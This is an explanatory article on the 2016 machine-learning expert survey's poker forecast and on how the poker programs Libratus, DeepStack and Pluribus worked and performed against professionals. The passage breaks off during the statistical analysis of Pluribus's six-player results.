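# The 2016 expert survey forecast that AI would play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker

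## What the survey asked about poker, and what researchers answered

In May and June 2016, a small team asked several hundred machine learning researchers when AI would be able to do each of 32 tasks, from folding laundry to proving publishable theorems. One of the tasks was to play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker. By then, a computer had beaten the world chess champion, in 1997, and DeepMind's AlphaGo had beaten Lee Sedol at Go, in March 2016, but in both games each player sees the whole board. Poker players have to bet without seeing their opponents' cards, and without revealing their own hand by how they bet.

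The form of poker that matters most here is no-limit hold'em. Each player holds two private cards. The dealer turns up five shared cards in stages (three, then one, then one more), and the players bet before the first stage and after each stage. "No-limit" means that a player may bet any amount up to all their chips. If all but one player folds, the remaining player wins the pot. Otherwise, the pot goes to the best five-card hand that a player can make from their two cards and the five shared ones. Two players must put in money before they see their cards, so that there is always money to win. One puts in the small blind and the other puts in the larger big blind. Players use the big blind as their unit, so they might say that someone has "a hundred big blinds".

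A heads-up game has two players, while multiplayer tables usually seat six to ten. In a cash game, the chips are money, the blinds stay the same, and a player who goes broke can buy more chips or leave. In a tournament, everyone pays the same entry fee for the same number of chips, the blinds go up on a schedule, and anyone who runs out of chips is eliminated, though some events sell a second entry. Prizes depend on finishing order, with most of the money going to the top finishers.

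The World Series of Poker is an annual festival, usually in Las Vegas, with dozens of separate tournaments in several kinds of poker. Players win individual tournaments rather than the whole series, so "winning the World Series" most likely means winning the Main Event, the no-limit hold'em championship, which costs $10,000 to enter and draws thousands of players.

### The question

For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Katja Grace, John Salvatier, Allan Dafoe, Baobao Zhang and Owain Evans sent a survey to every researcher who had published at the 2015 NIPS and ICML conferences, two of the main venues in machine learning. Grace and Salvatier worked at AI Impacts, a project that studies forecasts about AI. Of the 1,634 researchers contacted, 352 (21%) responded between 3 May and 28 June 2016. Each respondent saw four of the 32 tasks, drawn at random, so about 44 would be expected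 to see the poker task, and 37 gave usable answers about it.

So these are quick guesses, from people whom nobody had picked for knowing anything about poker.

AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout* gives the full item as respondents saw it: "Play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker." It doesn't specify the event, the variant of the game, or whether the program gets one attempt or many. Some other items were much more detailed. The StarCraft item, for example, required a program to beat the best human players at least half the time, working from a video of the screen, and listed what makes the game hard.

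The poker task shares a definition of feasibility with the survey's other 31 tasks. A task counted as feasible once a top-funded lab would need less than a year to build a program for it, whether or not any lab would want to. A program therefore doesn't have to enter the World Series, or even exist, for the forecast to come true. The definition also allows up to a year to build the program. Someone who wrote "zero years" in June 2016 meant that a rich lab starting that month could have had its poker champion by June 2017, and someone who wrote "three years" could be right even if the first such program appeared nearly four years after the survey.

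### Two groups, two answers

The team put the question in two forms and gave each respondent only one. In the fixed-probabilities framing, people wrote down how many years it would take until the task was feasible with a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance. In the fixed-years framing, people wrote down the chance that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. (Grace and colleagues' own text has 25 in place of 20, which looks like a slip, since the questionnaire has 20.)

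AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) lists the median answers. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed the 2016 data and gives the spread around those medians. Twenty people answered about poker in the first form and 17 in the second. The dates below count from the end of May 2016, the midpoint of the survey.

| What respondents estimated | Lowest | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile | Highest |
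|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 0 | 1 | 1 (mid-2017) | 2 | 10 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 0 | 2 | 3 (mid-2019) | 5 | 15 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 0 | 4.5 | 5.5 (late 2021) | 10 | 20 |
| Chance within 10 years (by mid-2026) | 0% | 50% | 70% | 80% | 100% |
| Chance within 20 years (by mid-2036) | 0% | 75% | 90% | 99% | 100% |
| Chance within 50 years (by mid-2066) | 20% | 95% | 99% | 100% | 100% |

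The two groups' median answers are inconsistent. The first group gave a 90% chance of an AI poker champion by late 2021, while the second gave only a 70% chance by mid-2026 and didn't reach 90% until 2036.

Drawing a smooth curve through each set of medians shows the size of the gap. The curve for the first group is above 99% by the ten-year mark, where the second group's median was 70%. An exponential curve set to 70% after 10 years gives 91% after 20 and 99.8% after 50, almost exactly matching the second group's medians. That curve crosses 50% after about 5.8 years, in early 2022. The first group, asked directly for the 50% date, gave a median of mid-2019.

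The two groups had 20 and 17 people, so some of this difference could be chance. But Grace and colleagues saw a framing effect in all their prediction questions and in their pilot studies, generally in the same direction. The effect was still there seven years later. The survey's main question was about when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. AI Impacts reports that the median respondent asked for a date put a 50% chance at 40 years, while the median respondent asked for the probability within 40 years gave 30%.

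Nobody seems to know why this happens. For poker, a plausible partial explanation is that the earliest date in the fixed-years form was ten years away. Someone who expected the milestone in three years could only give a high probability for the ten-year date, and people are often reluctant to give very high probabilities.

Individual researchers also disagreed a lot. In the first group, the middle half of the dates for a 50% chance fell between mid-2018 and mid-2021, but one person answered 2031, and at least one answered zero years even for a 90% chance. In the second group, someone gave the task no chance within 20 years. Poker still ranked as one of the easier tasks, since only one of the 32, beating the best humans at new levels of the video game Angry Birds, had an earlier date in the published aggregate.

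### From 37 people to one date

Grace and colleagues published a figure of 3.6 years for poker, which means about January 2020. They calculated it from the survey responses, and no respondent gave it as an answer.

Each respondent had supplied three points, each a number of years paired with a probability. The team fitted a curve to those three points, using the gamma distribution. This is a flexible family of curves that start at 0% today and climb towards 100%, and two numbers fix which member of the family you have. The shape, k, governs the form of the climb: with k = 1 the curve rises fastest at the very start, while a larger k makes it wait at first and then climb. The scale, θ, stretches the whole thing along the time axis. In symbols, the probability that the task is feasible by year t is

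F(t) = (1/Γ(k)) ∫ x^(k−1) e^(−x) dx, with x running from 0 to t/θ,

where Γ(k) is just the constant that makes the total come to 1. For each person a computer looked for the k and θ that made the sum of squared gaps between the curve and the three stated probabilities as small as possible.

That gives 37 curves. The team then took the plain average of their heights at every future date:

F̄(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + F₃₇(t)] / 37.

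This average is the aggregate forecast, and it reaches 50% at t = 3.6 years. It combines responses from both framings because the team knew of no clear guidance on which framing gives more accurate forecasts. That is reasonable, but it makes 3.6 years a compromise between two groups that in effect gave different answers.

Zhang and colleagues fitted the same kind of curve to each person's answers from the same survey. They then drew a single gamma curve using the median shape parameter and the median scale parameter. It reaches 50% at 2021.4, or late May 2021, five years after the survey. When they went back to averaging probabilities, they got 2020.1, close to the original figure. The choice of method alone moves the forecast by about 16 months.

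For example, suppose three people's curves all have shape 1 and reach 50% at 1, 4 and 10 years. The median shape is 1 and the median scale is the second person's, so the median-parameters method gives 4 years. Averaging the probabilities gives 3.1 years, because by then the three people are at 89%, 42% and 20%, which average to 50%. The average includes the first person's full 89%, whereas the median-parameters method takes into account only that this person's scale is below the middle one.

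Some respondents to the poker question thought the task was feasible immediately or almost immediately. As one would expect given those answers, the averaged curve is more spread out than the median-parameters curve. It reaches 25% in late 2017 and 75% at the start of 2025, while the median-parameters curve reaches 25% in August 2019 and 75% in October 2023. Averaging keeps the disagreement between respondents, which appears as a long, slow rise, while taking medians removes most of it.

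Zhang and colleagues give decent reasons for their choice. Some earlier research found the method more accurate, and outliers affect it less. The analysis plan they filed in advance named the averaging method instead, but they disclose the change and report both results. With 37 answers, the data do little to settle which method is better. Depending on how the question was framed and how the answers are combined, the even-odds date ranges from mid-2019 to early 2022, and "three to four years" describes the earlier part of that range.

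### What later surveys did with the question

Zhang and colleagues ran a follow-up survey, mostly in September and October 2019. They left out poker because they thought Pluribus, a program from Facebook and Carnegie Mellon, had already accomplished the task by beating professionals at six-player hold'em that July. For the remaining tasks, they changed the test from "feasible" to "achieved and made public", because outsiders can check whether a task has been publicly achieved but can mostly only argue about whether it is feasible.

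AI Impacts kept the poker question when it repeated its own survey in 2022, and the median answer was 2027. Taken at face value, researchers in 2022 thought the task was five years away, while those surveyed in 2016 had thought it was three or four.

The 2023 survey also asked about poker. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers and collected around 250 estimates per task. They included every task from 2016 "regardless of whether the authors would judge them to be achieved". Poker isn't on their list of tasks that respondents expected to take more than ten years. Across the 32 repeated tasks, the even-odds date moved one year earlier on average between 2022 and 2023, with 21 tasks moving earlier and 11 later.

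Many respondents to the 2022 survey probably hadn't heard about the poker results, since machine learning is a big field and few people in it work on card games. But that is unlikely to fully explain their estimate of 2027. Even respondents who knew nothing about poker programs had seen six years of fast progress in the rest of the field, which should, if anything, have led them to predict a shorter wait than respondents did in 2016.

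Asking how many years it will be until a task is feasible implies that it isn't feasible yet. Some respondents who half remembered a headline about poker may therefore have concluded that the survey team had something harder in mind. Respondents could answer zero, and at least one did in 2016, but they needed some confidence to suggest that the question was out of date.

Others may have known about the results and read the wording strictly. No program had won the Main Event, and beating a table of professionals is different from outlasting thousands of entrants. The lack of a win doesn't count against feasibility, because the survey's definition of "feasible" set aside whether any lab would bother to enter. It's reasonable to doubt that the skill carries over to a tournament, but only respondents who knew the research and had thought about tournaments would have had that doubt, and there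 can't have been many of them in a survey that people click through in a few minutes.

The remaining explanation is habit, and the 2016 data offer some support for it. Of the 32 median answers for a 50% chance, 15 were exactly ten years and another four were exactly five. In the fixed-years framing, the medians for poker and StarCraft were identical, at 70%, 90% and 99%, although the people who named dates thought StarCraft would take two years longer. It looks as if many respondents sorted tasks into "soon", "a while" and "a long while" and then gave a round number for each, with "about five years" usually meaning "soon".

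The arithmetic shifts the answers in the same direction. If a respondent in the fixed-years framing writes 95% for ten years, an exponential curve through that point reaches 50% after 2.3 years. The respondent would have to write 100% in all three boxes to be recorded as believing that the milestone had already been reached.

The likeliest explanation is a mixture of causes, mainly lack of knowledge and habit, both made worse by the form of the question. Roughly a tenth of respondents to the 2016 questionnaire saw an optional box for comments on how they had interpreted the tasks. A few dozen such comments from people who answered about poker in 2022 would be better evidence than this reasoning. Without them, the 2027 figure is weak evidence about poker programs, and somewhat stronger evidence that a researcher's forecast for a task outside their own specialty can miss a result published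 three years earlier.

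## Libratus and two-player hold'em, 2017

At the time of the 2016 survey, computers played heads-up limit hold'em, in which every bet has a fixed size, almost perfectly, but they still lost to professionals at another form of hold'em. In January 2015, Bowling, Burch and colleagues (2015) announced in *Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker is Solved* that they had "essentially" solved the limit game. Against the best possible opponent, their program Cepheus loses an average of 0.986 thousandths of a big blind (mbb) per hand. Professionals consider 50 mbb per hand a sizable margin, and a player who folds every hand loses 750, according to *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017).

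*Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (2017), the extended version of the paper, defines "essentially" using a hypothetical person who plays 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years, and always makes the most damaging reply to Cepheus. If the program's weakness is below about 1 mbb per hand, even that lifetime of results couldn't show with 95% confidence that its play was imperfect.

No-limit hold'em is a far bigger game than limit. The heads-up no-limit game that researchers use has about 10^161 decision points, compared with about 10^14 for heads-up limit, mostly because players can choose any bet size. Programs were already attempting no-limit in 1984, when one called ORAC played champions at the World Series of Poker and mostly lost, according to *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, an overview of AI results.

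The best evidence from just before the survey was also a loss for the computer. In April and May 2015, four heads-up specialists (Dong Kim, Jason Les, Bjorn Li and Doug Polk) played 80,000 hands against Claudico, a program from Carnegie Mellon University, and finished 732,713 chips ahead. With a big blind of 100 chips, that is 92 mbb per hand. *My Reflections on the First Man vs. Machine No-Limit Texas Hold 'em Competition* (Ganzfried, 2015) reports that the margin was significant at the 90% level but not the 95% level. The university's announcement, *Pros Rake In More Chips Than Computer Program During Poker Contest* (Spice and Watts, 2015), called the result a "statistical tie", which seems generous to Claudico. It also suggested that the program might need only another year to be clearly better than the professionals, but this took 20 months.

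Claudico's worst-played hands came from rounding bet sizes. Its strategy covered only certain sizes, so it treated any other bet as one of the nearby sizes. In one hand that Ganzfried describes, it rounded an opponent's raise down, counted its own contribution as about 7,000 chips when it had put in close to 10,000, and folded. Claudico needed to win about a quarter of the time for a call to be profitable, and it would have won about a third of the time against the cards the opponent held.

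### Why hidden cards make poker different

A chess program can search forward from the current position, almost regardless of how the game reached it, but a poker program can't, because a bet's value depends on what the opponent thinks it means.

Suppose all five shared cards are out, the pot holds 100 chips and a player bets another 100. The opponent has to risk 100 to win 200. If a third of the player's bets in this spot are bluffs, calling wins 200 one time in three and loses 100 two times in three, which averages zero, the same as folding. If the player bluffs more often, the opponent can profit by always calling. If the player bluffs less often, the opponent can fold and avoid losing chips to the strong hands.

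The right number of bluffs depends on how many strong hands the player would bet in the same spot. That number depends on how the player would have bet every possible hand in the earlier rounds, not just the one they hold. A program therefore needs a plan for the whole game and can't work out the last round separately.

The plan that researchers aim for is an equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing their own strategy alone. Write u₁(σ₁, σ₂) for the first player's average winnings when the two players use strategies σ₁ and σ₂. The pair is an equilibrium if

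u₁(σ₁, σ₂) ≥ u₁(σ₁′, σ₂) for every alternative strategy σ₁′,

and the same holds for the second player.

In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss. The second player's equilibrium strategy is therefore already the most damaging reply to the first player's equilibrium strategy, σ₁, and any other reply leaves the first player with at least as much. Heads-up hold'em is symmetric once the players take turns as dealer, so a player who sticks to an equilibrium strategy can't lose on average, even to an opponent who knows the strategy in full. Researchers measure how far a real strategy falls short of this guarantee by its exploitability, which is how much it would lose per hand, on average, to an opponent who plays the best possible reply.

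The guarantee limits a player's losses but is little help in predicting winnings. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium strategy is to pick at random, which only breaks even on average against someone who always plays rock. Poker players make many mistakes that lose chips even against an equilibrium strategy, such as folding hands that are too good to fold. But a program playing an equilibrium strategy doesn't look for an opponent's bad habits.

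### Reaching an equilibrium through self-play

*Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information* (Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues, 2007) introduced counterfactual regret minimization, the standard way to approximate an equilibrium in poker. A program using this method plays an enormous number of hands against itself. At each decision point, it keeps a running total for every action, called the regret, which is how much more that action would have earned over all the hands so far than the mix of actions the program was using.

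The next time it reaches the decision point, it chooses actions in proportion to their positive regrets:

probability of action a = R⁺(a) / [sum of R⁺ over all the actions],

where R⁺ is the regret if it is positive and zero otherwise. If no action has positive regret, the program picks one at random. This rule is known as regret matching.

Suppose the choices are to raise, call or fold, and the regrets so far are 30, 10 and 0. They add up to 40, so the program raises with probability 30/40 = 75%, calls with probability 10/40 = 25% and never folds. In the next simulated hand, suppose raising would lose 8 chips from this point on, calling would win 4 and folding would win or lose nothing. The 75/25 mix would average 0.75 × (−8) + 0.25 × 4 = −5 chips. Raising is 3 chips worse than that, calling is 9 better and folding is 5 better. Adding these differences to the old regrets gives 27, 19 and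 5, so the new probabilities are 53%, 37% and 10%.

The full method is called "counterfactual" because it weights each decision point by how often the cards and the opponent's play would lead there if the player were trying to reach it.

The average of all the mixes used along the way approaches an equilibrium, though the mix at any one moment can swing widely. Zinkevich and colleagues use a known theorem that in a two-player zero-sum game, if each player's average regret is below ε, neither can gain more than 2ε by switching away from the average strategies. Their contribution was to show that keeping regret low at each decision point separately is enough to keep it low for the whole game. Their upper limit on average regret shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of rounds of self-play, so halving it takes four times as many rounds.

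### The three parts of Libratus

Libratus was Carnegie Mellon's successor to Claudico. Brown and Sandholm, in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*, describe how it worked.

The first part is the blueprint strategy, which the program computed before play for a simplified version of the game. The simplified game leaves out most bet sizes, since a player should respond to a bet of $101 in nearly the same way as a bet of $100. It keeps every hand separate in the first two betting rounds but groups similar hands in the last two. In the third round, 55 million possible hands go into 2.5 million groups, and in the fourth, 2.4 billion go into 1.25 million. Libratus solved the simplified game with a version of counterfactual regret minimization that samples hands instead of working through all of them. It used no records of human play. Spice (2017), in *Poker Play Begins in "Brains Vs. AI"*,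 puts the computation at about 15 million core hours, or roughly 1,700 years on a single processor core.

The blueprint strategy wasn't especially strong by itself. It lost by 8 mbb per hand, with a margin of error of 15, to Baby Tartanian8, Brown and Sandholm's earlier program, which won the 2016 computer poker championship. The full program beat Baby Tartanian8 by 63 mbb per hand, with a margin of error of 28. Most of the improvement came from the second part, subgame solving, which replaces the rough later portion of the blueprint during play.

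From the third betting round onwards, and sometimes earlier, Libratus computed a new strategy for the rest of the hand, treating every possible holding separately. Older programs had done something similar but assumed that the opponent had followed the blueprint strategy up to that point, which an opponent could exploit by playing differently. Libratus mostly used a safer method. For each hand the simulated opponent might hold, it can either play on against Libratus's new strategy or stop and take the blueprint strategy's estimate of what that hand is worth.

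If the estimate for a pair of nines is 40 chips, for example, and the new strategy would let the opponent win 60 with them, the simulated opponent plays on whenever it has nines. Libratus loses chips as a result, so the calculation moves towards a strategy that lets the opponent win less with nines. Brown and Sandholm prove that if every estimate is within Δ of the true value, the resulting strategy is at most 2Δ more exploitable than the best strategy available for that part of the game.

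They tested this on small versions of poker where they could calculate exploitability exactly. In one, the blueprint strategy alone was exploitable for 41 mbb per hand. The older, unsafe method raised that to 397, and the safe method lowered it to about 10. In another small game the unsafe method was less exploitable than the safe one, at 5.5 mbb per hand against 22.6. Libratus used the unsafe method once per hand, when it first reached the third round, and the safe one after that, so the program that played the match didn't have a complete guarantee.

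The solving was also "nested", meaning that Libratus repeated it whenever the opponent made a bet outside the simplified game. This dealt with Claudico's rounding problem. In a small test game, nested safe solving cut exploitability to 119 mbb per hand, from 1,465 with the best rounding method. Libratus still rounded most bets in the first two rounds. *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (2018) explains that Libratus always solved to the end of the hand, which took too much computation to do in real time from that early in the hand.

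The third part filled some of these gaps overnight. After each day's play, Libratus looked for first-round bet sizes that the professionals used often and that were far from any size in the blueprint strategy. It picked three, and a supercomputer computed replies to them. Replies that had converged well enough by morning were added to the blueprint strategy. Libratus mainly used the professionals' bets to find gaps in its own strategy, whereas most poker programs that learn from their opponents try to exploit the opponents' mistakes, which makes the programs themselves easier to exploit.

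### The January 2017 match

The match ran from 11 to 30 January 2017 at Rivers Casino in Pittsburgh. Les and Kim returned from the 2015 contest, and Daniel McAulay and Jimmy Chou joined them. All four specialised in heads-up no-limit hold'em. Spice reports that betting sites put the odds against Libratus at between 4-to-1 and 5-to-1, so bettors also expected an AI win to take longer.

The players and Libratus played 120,000 hands, 50% more than in 2015. To reduce the effect of luck, the organisers put the players in pairs and mirrored the deals. Each player in a pair received the cards that Libratus held against the other, so when one player had good cards, Libratus had the same cards against their partner. One player in each pair sat in a separate room. Both sides started every hand with 20,000 chips, or 200 big blinds.

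The chips had no cash value, but prize money gave the players a reason to try. Each was guaranteed $20,000 from a $200,000 pool, and their shares of the remaining $120,000 depended on how much better they did than the worst of the four. If the split was proportional, as it was in 2015, Kim earned about $74,000 and Les earned $20,000. This rewarded the players for beating each other as much as for beating Libratus, but they still seem to have cooperated. In Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros*, Brown describes them studying and planning together throughout.

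Libratus won by 1,766,250 chips, or 147 mbb per hand. The individual results come from a news report, *In major AI win, Libratus beats four top poker pros*, and add up to the university's total. The last column is calculated by assuming that each player played a quarter of the hands.

| Player | Chips lost to Libratus | Loss in mbb per hand |
|---|---|---|
| Dong Kim | 85,649 | 29 |
| Daniel McAulay | 277,657 | 93 |
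| Jimmy Chou | 522,857 | 174 |
| Jason Les | 880,087 | 293 |
| All four | 1,766,250 | 147 |

Brown and Sandholm give a p-value of 0.0002 for the overall result, meaning that luck alone would produce a margin this large about once in 5,000 such matches. That implies a standard error of about 40 mbb per hand, so Libratus's true advantage was probably between 70 and 225. If results varied as much from hand to hand in 2015, the standard error for that match's 80,000 hands was about 50. Claudico's loss of 92 was slightly less than two standard errors, so it fell just short of the usual 95% threshold for statistical significance.

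The p-value treats the hands as independent samples from an unchanging contest, although the players adjusted their tactics and Libratus changed every night. Brown and Sandholm acknowledge this and offer the figure as a rough guide to the variance. The calculation also counts some luck that the mirrored deals removed, which makes the result look less significant than it was. Neither problem is nearly large enough to overturn the team result.

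The individual results are less certain. Brown and Sandholm write that Libratus beat each of the four, and it did win chips from each of them. But the standard error over 30,000 hands is around 80 mbb per hand, so Kim's loss of 29 and McAulay's loss of 93 could easily be due to luck.

It's also hard to say how much the overnight repairs helped. *CMU Artificial Intelligence Is Tough Poker Player* (Spice and Allen, 2017) reports that Libratus led by 459,154 chips after 49,240 hands, which is 93 mbb per hand. Over the remaining hands it won 185 mbb per hand. The increase fits Chou's remark during the match that the program was getting better every day, but the players may also have been getting tired, and a difference of this size could easily be chance.

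### DeepStack

A second program, DeepStack, had beaten professionals a few weeks earlier. Developed mainly at the University of Alberta, it played 33 professionals from 17 countries between 7 November and 12 December 2016. It won by 492 mbb per hand over 44,852 hands, more than four standard errors from zero. DeepStack solves a small part of the game each time it has to act, instead of computing a strategy for the whole game in advance. A neural network estimates what each hand will be worth beyond the part being solved. DeepStack needed under five seconds per decision on a single graphics card, whereas Libratus used about 600 nodes of a supercomputer.

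DeepStack's margin was more than three times Libratus's, but its opponents were probably much weaker. Brown and Sandholm point out that these players weren't heads-up specialists. Only 11 of the 33 finished the 3,000 hands they were asked to play, and only the top three won any money. Using a method that removes much of the luck from the results, Moravčík and colleagues found a statistically significant win against 10 of those 11. DeepStack is good evidence that Libratus's success didn't depend on one team's approach or on a supercomputer, but the Libratus match is the better test against top players.

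### What the match left open

By the end of January 2017, a program could beat specialists at heads-up no-limit hold'em when both sides started each hand with 200 big blinds. The professionals lost even though they had better conditions for finding a weakness than most poker players ever get. Each had 20 days against the same opponent and three partners to compare notes with. In April, a version of Libratus also beat six Chinese players over 36,000 hands, according to *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Chinese Poker Players* (Spice, 2017).

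Resetting the stacks made every hand a fresh sample of the same game, which helps with statistics. It also meant that Libratus never had to play with only 15 big blinds left, or against someone with five times its chips. Its blueprint strategy was for hands that start with 20,000 chips on each side, and other stack sizes would need separate calculations. These would probably take more computing time but no new ideas, at least with two players, because short stacks allow fewer possible bets and so make the game smaller to solve.

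Having only one opponent is a more serious limit. Brown and Sandholm note that the two-player game rules out collusion and keeps one bad player's mistakes from making a mediocre player look good. That makes it a cleaner test of skill, but most poker has more than two players. With a third player, the proof that an equilibrium strategy can't lose on average no longer holds, because two opponents can both change their play, even without meaning to cooperate, in ways that cost the equilibrium player money. Libratus's whole design relied on that proof, so its win over four specialists in one-on-one games couldn't show that the same approach would work at a full table.

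## Pluribus and six-player hold'em, 2019

With three players, an equilibrium strategy can lose because the other two may be playing a different equilibrium. Suppose three players each show heads or tails, and anyone who differs from the other two pays them one chip each. Everyone flipping a fair coin is an equilibrium, since nobody can gain by doing something else. Everyone always showing heads is also an equilibrium, since a player who switched to tails would pay two chips. If one player flips a coin while the other two always show heads, the coin-flipper is the odd one out half the time and loses an average of one chip per round. This happens even though all three are playing equilibrium strategies and the other two never agreed to cooperate.

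This can't happen in a two-player zero-sum game, because if the players choose strategies from different equilibria, those strategies still form an equilibrium together. Brown and Sandholm (2019) illustrate the problem with the Lemonade Stand Game, in which each player picks a point on a ring and wants to be as far as possible from the others. Any evenly spaced arrangement is an equilibrium, and there are infinitely many of them. If each player works one out alone, the points they pick probably won't be evenly spaced.

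Equilibria are also hard to find in games with three or more players. Nobody knows an efficient method, and the best algorithm guaranteed to find an equilibrium can handle only a few strategies per player. Brown and Sandholm therefore aimed instead for a program that consistently beats elite professionals in practice. This goal is also closer to the survey question, which asks only whether a program could win.

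### How Pluribus works

Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm built Pluribus at Carnegie Mellon University and Facebook AI. Brown was working at Facebook while finishing a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon, according to the university's *Carnegie Mellon and Facebook AI Beats Professionals in Six-Player Poker* (2019).

Like Libratus, Pluribus starts from a blueprint strategy that it learns through counterfactual regret minimization. Six copies of Pluribus play each other, without using records of human play. With six players, nobody can prove that this process approaches an equilibrium.

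Pluribus plays at random at first, and those early hands can mislead it for a long time, so it gives later rounds of self-play more weight. If round 1 counts once, round 2 twice and so on, then after 100 rounds the first round makes up 1/5,050 of the total weight, instead of 1/100. Brown and Sandholm (2019), in *Supplementary Materials for Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, suspect that this weighting made learning about three times faster. Pluribus also skipped actions with very bad records most of the time, which perhaps made learning twice as fast again.

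Pluribus's blueprint strategy is very coarse. It sorts the possible hands in the third betting round into 200 groups, compared with 2.5 million for Libratus. Pluribus follows the blueprint for most of the first betting round and always searches for a better strategy from the second round onwards.

Libratus searched to the end of the hand, which takes too much computation with several players. Pluribus often stops earlier. In the second betting round, if more than two players are still in the hand, it looks ahead to the start of the third round, or to just after the second raise if that comes sooner. It then needs an estimate of what the hand is worth at that point.

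A poker program can't rely on a single number for each position where its search stops, as a chess program can. In rock-paper-scissors, if the search assumes that the opponent will pick at random, rock, paper and scissors all look equally good. The program might settle on always playing rock, which loses if the opponent switches to always playing paper. *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* solved this problem for two players by letting the opponent choose among several ways of playing the rest of the hand, so the search has to find a strategy that does well against all of them.

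Pluribus extends the choice to every player still in the hand, including itself. Each can continue with the blueprint strategy or with one of three altered versions of it. Each version multiplies the probability of one action (folding, calling or raising) by five, then rescales the probabilities so that they total 100%. If the blueprint strategy folds 20% of the time, calls 60% and raises 20%, the version that favours folding folds 56%, calls 33% and raises 11%. In the earlier two-player method, only the opponent could choose, which made the program play too cautiously.

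Pluribus judges what opponents may be holding by using the "unsafe" shortcut that Libratus used once per hand. Brown and Sandholm prefer it because it tends to win more in practice and makes the search about four times faster. To limit the risk, Pluribus starts each search from the beginning of the current betting round, which allows for opponents having changed their strategy since then. But there is no proven limit on how much a clever opponent could win from Pluribus.

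### What it cost

Computing the blueprint strategy took 12,400 core hours, or eight days on one 64-core server with less than 512 GB of memory. That was about 1/1,200 of the core hours Libratus needed, and Brown and Sandholm estimated the cost at about $144 at the cloud rates of the time. During play, Pluribus ran on two ordinary Intel processors of a model launched in 2014.

Large labs had machines like these in June 2016 but lacked the search method, which Brown and Sandholm estimate cut the computation needed by a factor of at least 100,000. Facebook AI (2019) adds that the earlier techniques couldn't have handled six players even with 10,000 times as much computing power. Even a rich lab would therefore have needed to invent something like the search method, which first appeared, for two players, in 2018. The $144 also excludes the cost of the research, since Pluribus reuses large parts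 of the code that Sandholm's group had built up over 16 years.

### Five professionals against one copy

In the first experiment, one copy of Pluribus played against five professionals at a time, from a pool of 13 who had each won at least $1 million playing poker. Jimmy Chou, Dong Kim, Jason Les and Daniel McAulay had all lost to Libratus. The others were Seth Davies, Michael Gagliano, Anthony Gregg, Linus Loeliger, Greg Merson (who won the Main Event in 2012), Nicholas Petrangelo, Sean Ruane, Trevor Savage and Jacob Toole. The experiment lasted 10,000 hands over 12 days. The professionals knew which player was Pluribus but knew each other only by aliases.

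Facebook provided $50,000 to pay the players. Each player's base rate was $1 per hand, which rose or fell by half a cent for every mbb (thousandth of a big blind) per hand that the player won or lost on average, after a correction for luck. The rate could not go below $0.40 or above $1.60. As in a normal cash game, players earned as much by beating each other as by beating Pluribus.

Pluribus won 47.7 mbb per hand, with a standard error of 25.0 and a p-value of 0.028. In Science News' *Artificial intelligence has now pretty much conquered poker*, Brown says elite professionals aspire to win roughly this much from weaker players.

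However, Pluribus lost chips in this experiment. Kim and Sandholm (2026) report an uncorrected loss of 70 mbb per hand, with a standard error of 88, in *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*. The result becomes a win only after a correction called AIVAT, which Burch, Schmid and colleagues (2016) developed to remove some of the luck from poker results.

AIVAT compares what happened with what could have happened. Suppose Pluribus is equally likely to bet or check, and a rough estimate puts the value of betting at 30 chips and checking at 10, for an average of 20. AIVAT subtracts 10 chips from Pluribus's result if it bets and adds 10 if it checks. Over many hands these adjustments cancel out, so the corrected score has the same long-run average as the real one. This is true even if the estimates are bad, though bad estimates remove less luck.

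AIVAT makes the same kind of adjustment for the cards and averages over the other hands Pluribus could have held. It can't do this for human decisions, because nobody knows how often a given professional would have bluffed. In Burch and colleagues' tests on heads-up no-limit hold'em, AIVAT cut the standard deviation by 68%, so a match needs only about a tenth as many hands for the same precision.

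In the Pluribus experiment, AIVAT raised the result by 118 mbb per hand to correct for bad luck. If the correction and the corrected score are roughly independent, the two standard errors imply that the correction has a standard deviation of √(88² − 25²) ≈ 84 mbb per hand. Pluribus's bad luck was then about 1.4 standard deviations, which is not unusual.

A bigger worry is that AIVAT is easy to abuse. Kim and Sandholm show that someone who chooses the estimates after seeing the hands can produce almost any result. Using the hands from this experiment, they produced one set of estimates under which every player at the table won more than 2,000 mbb per hand. With other sets, they could appear to prove that any given player had won, or that the same player had lost. They recommend fixing the estimates before looking at the data. They know of no published use of AIVAT that broke this rule, and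 they say the 2019 results were correct.

Sandholm is an author of both papers, though, and outsiders can't repeat the calculation. It requires the probabilities behind each of Pluribus's decisions, and Brown and Sandholm kept the code private because people play poker for money. They also disclose that they own stakes in two companies that license most of the code. Without those probabilities, Kim and Sandholm could correct only for the luck of the cards. Their estimates ranged from about even to a loss of 98 mbb per hand, with standard errors of 74 or more, which is too imprecise to confirm or contradict the published win. Readers have to take the corrected figure on trust, but it is probably right, since the method is sound and nothing suggests that anyone misused it.

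Even the corrected win is only just significant. The usual two-sided 95% interval is

47.7 ± 1.96 × 25.0, or from −1.3 to 96.7 mbb per hand,

which includes zero. Brown and Sandholm used a one-sided test, which asks only whether Pluribus was winning. That test requires a margin of 1.645 standard errors, or 41 mbb, whereas a two-sided test requires 1.96, or 49. The result falls between the two, and the two-sided p-value is 0.056.

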